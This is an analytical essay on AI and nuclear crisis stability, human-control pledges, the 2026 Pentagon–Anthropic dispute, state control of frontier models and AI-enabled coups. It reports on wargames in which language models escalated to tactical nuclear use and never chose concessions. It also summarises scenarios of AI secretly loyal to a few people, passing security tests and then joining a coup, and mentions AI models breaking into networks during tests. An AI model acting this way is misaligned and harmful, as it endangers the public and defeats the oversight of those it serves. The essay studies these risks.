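Better AI could have ended this crisis at the first step, by recognising from the drone's path that its rudder had jammed. Horowitz thinks that by recognising missile launches faster, AI could give leaders more time to deliberate, and so reduce the pressure to strike in response to a false warning. AI could also replace people who are tired, angry or poorly trained.

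He doubts that armed forces would be as careless as many warnings assume. Militaries want their weapons to work and test them, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Reliable control strengthens this side of the argument, because a government that ordered restraint could count on getting it. In October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. A controllable AI ordered to wait would have held its fire. Replacing people with obedient machines could reduce independent decisions that make the world more dangerous, as those officers' did, but also ones that make it safer, as Petrov's did.

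AI might also help governments understand each other. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI could serve as "cognitive infrastructure" for forecasting the consequences of a decision. Before a blockade, for example, leaders could use it to simulate the effects on the other country's politics and estimate the chance of escalation through that country's allies. Rivals would keep their own systems but could agree on how to test them and present the results. She thinks even partial agreement about the likely consequences of a move would give diplomats a basis for talks.

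Kreps assumes that governments can observe a moderate amount about each other's progress, and puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. She recognises that shared systems could spread flawed assumptions, and that even rare errors could compound over several steps of a decision. She proposes testing the systems early and agreeing on what to do when they fail.

A greater difficulty is that states benefit from hiding some of the facts a good forecast needs. If China revealed exactly what would make it fight over Taiwan, the United States could safely do anything short of that. Shared forecasts are therefore more promising for predicting accidents and economic side effects, where both sides want the truth, than for predicting how far a rival will escalate.

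### Which states are likely to automate dangerously

Horowitz expects the balance between these effects to depend largely on a state's confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to accept an unreliable system in return for speed, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack might consider automatic retaliation worth the risk of an accident. Experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggests that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible because people have less control over them.

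The evidence for Horowitz's claim is a handful of cases. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing launch authority to officers after an attack. Russia, which is weaker than the United States in conventional forces, has since shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and the Poseidon underwater drone. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber, and the general in charge of its bomber force said he liked having a "man in the loop". Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, similarly says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't.

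These cases fit the theory, but they also fit another explanation Horowitz discusses, that autocrats distrust their soldiers and may want machines that can't refuse an order. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies with reason to worry about their deterrents, so we can't tell from these cases which motive matters more. Horowitz says it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

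China could provide a better test. As its arsenal grows, it should become more confident that it can retaliate, while its government remains autocratic. If Horowitz is right, China's interest in risky automation should then fall, and Britain's should rise if its submarines become easier to find. Researchers would have to measure confidence separately, from patrols, alert levels and official documents, because inferring it from automation would make the argument circular. Much of this evidence is secret, so a convincing test may take decades.

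Horowitz expects the early hype about AI to give way to excessive distrust after a few accidents. People may then ignore a system that correctly identifies a false alarm. Training and experience should eventually bring their trust closer to the system's actual reliability.

### Crisis games played by language models

Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

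| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 7% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

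Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* made Payne's result sound more alarming, reporting that the models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of scenarios. In Payne's study, both sides sent nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, but a signal can be as little as putting forces on alert. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

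GPT-5.2 reached the worst option twice, both times by accident. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the change. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, so both choices were already extreme before the game replaced them.

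GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is weak evidence about hurried decisions, because the model knew which turn would be the last but didn't have less time to think. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines had different stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

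Earlier experiments had broadly similar results. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which Payne cites, several language models tended to escalate. In another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

None of this shows what human leaders would do with advice from controllable AI. Payne's models played the leaders, so no person could overrule them, and they had no cities to lose. They also weren't disobeying an order to compromise. A government could tell a controllable AI to look for concessions first, and it would do so. The games are a good reason not to assume that a model will be cautious without such instructions.

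In a more useful experiment, researchers would give some teams of officials an AI adviser and others none, and vary the adviser's instructions. They could also make some of the advice wrong and see how often the officials noticed.

### What governments have promised about human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) reports. Their statement was narrower than a 2022 paper in which the United States, Britain and France promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. According to Shanahan, the 2022 paper doesn't mention AI, and the United States dropped similar nuclear language from the final version of its declaration on military AI.

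In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, because they considered its language vague. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India nevertheless told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

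Before the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Pravda.Ru cited a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control. The declaration their presidents approved on 19 November contains no such agreement. Its full text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI. The dialogue has no time frame (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*), and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

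The next day Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that "super intelligence" should not act autonomously in major military actions. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) reported his remarks. If his account is accurate, the agreement goes further than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war. But this is one American official's account rather than an agreed text, and it doesn't define "major".

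In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

Perry World House wrote in November 2026 that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but had made no formal commitments to renounce it. There is little sign that governments want such a system now. Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that the Pentagon is prioritizing other uses, such as planning and intelligence analysis.

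Those other uses are the main gap in the pledges. In the Taiwan example, both governments could keep the 2024 promise and still reach the last step. A leader who approves a launch after two minutes with a mistaken AI estimate is still, strictly speaking, in control. Another gap is that Russia, North Korea and Pakistan, the states Horowitz thinks might be most tempted by automation, are not on his list of states that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. He expects such states to be less willing to sign an agreement, for the same reason that automation attracts them.

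War on the Rocks' 2024 article proposes that governments instead agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power stations. The limit would have to be very low, because even if each of nine states had only a one in 10,000 chance of an accidental launch every year, the chance of at least one launch in 50 years would be about 4 per cent. The proposal usefully covers warning systems as well as launch orders, but Shanahan says no current model can capture the complexity of nuclear command in a real crisis. Governments would struggle to calculate their own probability of accidental launch and would find a rival's even harder to check.

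Horowitz suggests a more modest agreement, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. Each side would share information about the autonomous systems it deployed and tell the other about accidents. Such an agreement might have stopped the Taiwan crisis when the rudder jammed. But he expects it to work best in peacetime, and a Chinese admiral whose frigate had just been hit might not believe it was an accident.

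## Whether states or firms would hold the power

Governments can promise that humans will stay in charge of nuclear weapons, but private companies build the AI that would advise those humans. Segal reports that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Public money drove much of the earlier research behind American power, including nuclear physics and the internet.

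Reliable control leaves open who is in charge, because more than one party can claim to be the operator. A company trains the model and decides which requests it will refuse. An army buys access and gives the model tasks, and a government makes laws that bind the company. When these parties disagree, the AI can't obey all of them. For example, an officer might order something that the company has trained the model to refuse.

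### What each side can withhold

A leading AI company has its own models, access to vast numbers of chips, and engineers who can improve the models. It can also choose its customers. Segal thinks companies could use this position to set technical standards before regulators do, or to cut a weaker state off from their models in a dispute over taxes. He adds that a company with superintelligence might be able to design new weapons and seize power itself.

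A company's offices and data centres are normally within reach of some government's police. That government can also stop buying from the company, ban its exports, change the law or take over the company.

Seizing a company's AI models is of limited use to a government while people still do most of the research. If the company's engineers refused to cooperate, even excellent models would soon fall behind. Their refusal would matter much less if AI did the research itself. By automating AI research, companies could therefore shift power from themselves to states.

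### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the limits on Claude, which American forces were already using. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it supported all lawful uses of AI for national security except the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said that such surveillance violated fundamental rights and that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. As far as it knew, these exceptions had not affected any government mission.

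Controllable AI would remove the objection about reliability but strengthen the one about surveillance, since a reliable model would be more effective at monitoring people.

The Pentagon had a different concern, that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government gave evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The company replied to the Pentagon that operational decisions belong to the military and that its limits concerned only broad areas of use.

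The Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would let it exclude the company's products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* says the Pentagon also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents make companies put defence orders first. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a government would not normally exclude a product as dangerous while compelling its supply as essential.

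In March, Defence Secretary Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws. An open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation had warned that such powers exist to keep out foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for keeping its safeguards. Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently.

| | Federal court in California, August | Federal appeals court in Washington, September |
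|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | An adversary | Any person |
| Whether the government must show hostile intent | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The exclusion was unlawful | The exclusion was lawful |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic "would actually sabotage its model" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The appeals court ruled two to one for the government. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), but the majority decided that the way Anthropic trained Claude could still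 constrain military operations (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

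So far the US government has shown that it can punish a company, which is easier than commanding one. Excluding Anthropic didn't give the Pentagon an unrestricted version of Claude, and it meant giving up a model that American forces were using in the war against Iran.

### Who may use the strongest cyber models

The government has had more success deciding who else may use a company's AI. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws, too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 50 organisations and proposed adding roughly 70 more. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that administration officials objected on security grounds. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work.

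The security concern was reasonable, because a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026). The concern about computing power was different, because it meant the government was competing with a company's other customers for a scarce product.

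On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine new models early. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the order doesn't make public release depend on government approval. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

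The government feared that users could get around the models' safeguards (Fortune, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow method that found minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

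OpenAI avoided a similar confrontation by agreeing to a government request. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in June, but first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Only customers the government had cleared could use Sol, the model's most capable version (Fortune). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress doubts that OpenAI's agreement was entirely voluntary, since the company must have noticed what the government had been doing.

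CNBC then reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was dictating who could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company may have the legal right to refuse a request and still expect an export ban if it refuses. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had reported in May that AI companies were cooperating to avoid harsher measures.

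The government has been much less demanding about what happens inside the companies. Under the voluntary White House accord of September, they are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### How centralisation changes the outcome

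A company's refusal matters more if the customer has no other supplier. If each company that could supply some military AI had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, a government with one potential supplier would have a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing, while a government with four would have about a 6 per cent chance. The Pentagon had made awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, so it could lose one and still have three suppliers. If only one company had AGI, the government would have far more to lose by excluding it, and far more reason to take it over.

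Centralisation also affects which country benefits. RAND's 2025 report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, explores eight possible futures. geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised AGI development strengthens the United States while other countries trail. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens US rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", countries stop developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction. Reliable control would make such a malfunction much less likely.

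The difference between the first two is plausible because a few guarded projects leak less than many open ones, and the United States has most of the computing power that a large project would need. But these scenarios are not forecasts, and a centralised project in China would presumably help China. Centralisation would also make control of the project matter more inside the leading country, because whoever gained it would have no domestic competitor.

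### How obedient AI could help a few people seize power

Obedient AI could help people seize power as well as keep it, because a coup usually needs the cooperation of many people who may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but special forces wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. In *AI-enabled coups*, a paper for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI more capable than humans could remove the need for such cooperation, even in established democracies.

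They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI project could secretly make its AI loyal to themselves, so that military robots using it passed security tests and later took part in a coup. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power gradually.

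If an army bought an AI that was secretly loyal to someone else, the AI would be under perfect control, but the army would be wrong about who controlled it. Making AI more obedient would not correct that mistake.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several outside groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

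Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that every system is compromised, but more likely that at least one is. If each of three suppliers had an independent 10 per cent chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its systems, the chance that all three had hidden one would be 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one had would be about 27 per cent. The policy makes sense if the uncompromised systems could stop a compromised one, and is dangerous if a single compromised system could do enough damage by itself. Sharing the best models more widely also gives foreign spies more places to steal them from, which was part of the problem with Mythos.

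Sceptics can also object that armies are a long way from replacing their soldiers. Steckler's barriers to military adoption, such as slow testing and old equipment, would hinder plotters too. This is a good reply to the robot army scenario, at least for now. It is less convincing as a reply to the scenario in which a small group uses exclusive access to AI to hack, blackmail and persuade its way into power, because the group would need no new weapons.

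Deciding who should write the rules is harder. A model that refuses to help with mass surveillance is a safeguard against a president who wants to rule by force, yet the appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier for such refusals. If companies wrote the rules, their executives would have a power that Davidson and colleagues also fear. Limits set publicly by a legislature would be better than rules written by the Pentagon or companies, though a legislature controlled by the president's allies might not set any.

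This also matters to foreign governments, which would have little reason to trust a promise of restraint from Washington if a small group could take over the American government and its AI.

### States without frontier AI

Most countries have no company or project that can build the best models, so they depend on decisions made in Washington, San Francisco or Beijing. This is true even of Britain, whose AI Security Institute is one of the world's best-funded government testing bodies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior American official explained the request by saying that the companies were American. Anthropic didn't give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model,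 but the institute's director said it still tested some of the most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Avoiding foreign AI altogether could be worse than relying on it. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* lists economic and military decline among the dangers for countries that adopt AI too slowly or badly. But a country that adopts AI quickly may come to rely on it for its hospitals, banks and army, and then has more to lose if a foreign supplier cuts off access. The June export ban hit customers in allied countries without warning.

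Segal says some countries that depend on others for AI hope to gain an advantage in one part of its production, such as chips, energy or data centres. The Netherlands already has one because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. In principle, the Netherlands could withhold these machines from a country that cut it off from AI.

Withholding supplies would work slowly, since the machines and chips already delivered would keep running. It would also invite retaliation. ASML's machines contain American parts, which helped Washington press the Dutch government into restricting sales to China. Several suppliers acting together would be harder to pressure. If Japan withheld its chemicals while the Netherlands withheld its machines, the leading country would have to replace both.

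Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer more independence. No foreign government can switch off a copy running in another country's data centre, and the new owner can train it further to remove unwanted refusals. But the owner still needs chips, which may be subject to export controls, and the developer may decide not to release the next version. An army would also have to worry that the developer had built a secret loyalty into the model.

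How well open models can substitute for the most advanced ones depends on how AI affects power. If Ding is right that wide use matters more than being first, a country could do well with open models a year behind. But if a short lead could bring one state dominance, year-old models would offer little protection.

### Why a rival may not distinguish a firm from its government

If an American company pulls ahead in AI, Chinese military leaders may conclude that the United States has pulled ahead. Patell and Guest argue that the American government could buy the company's best AI without owning the company, and that the two might become more closely connected in future. They add that even if this didn't happen, foreign governments might wrongly believe it had. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the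 company's abilities to the power of the American state.

The events of 2026 make this belief easier to hold. American officials helped decide who could use private companies' models, and spoke of aligning one of them with national interests. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to its armed forces, gives Americans similar grounds for suspicion. Anthropic's lawsuit is evidence that an American company can resist its government in public, but a Chinese planner would notice that Anthropic has so far lost one of its two cases.

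Company promises are therefore only weakly reassuring. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that Washington would use a company's AI against them, and the company pledges to refuse. If they see a 70 per cent chance that the government could overrule the company or find another supplier, the pledge lowers their estimate only to 35 per cent.

A government's promise of restraint means little if companies can ignore it. To make such a promise believable, Washington would have to show that it controls US AI companies, but each new private model would then look to rivals like a government project. Showing control is probably still worth it if the government accepts limits that rivals can check, because rivals would then have one party to negotiate with.

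The US-China channel for AI incidents would be less useful if an American company's AI escaped control and broke into a Chinese network, because Washington might not have known that the company was running a test. AI models have already broken into an Australian government website during tests.

Threats of sabotage are supposed to make a government call off a bid for dominance, which works only if the government can stop the company making the bid. The June export ban showed that Washington could get two models switched off within hours. But the ban only restricted who could use them, and Anthropic's American staff could have gone on training successor models. An intelligence recursion would happen inside a company before it released anything, and at that stage the US government currently relies largely on voluntary commitments.
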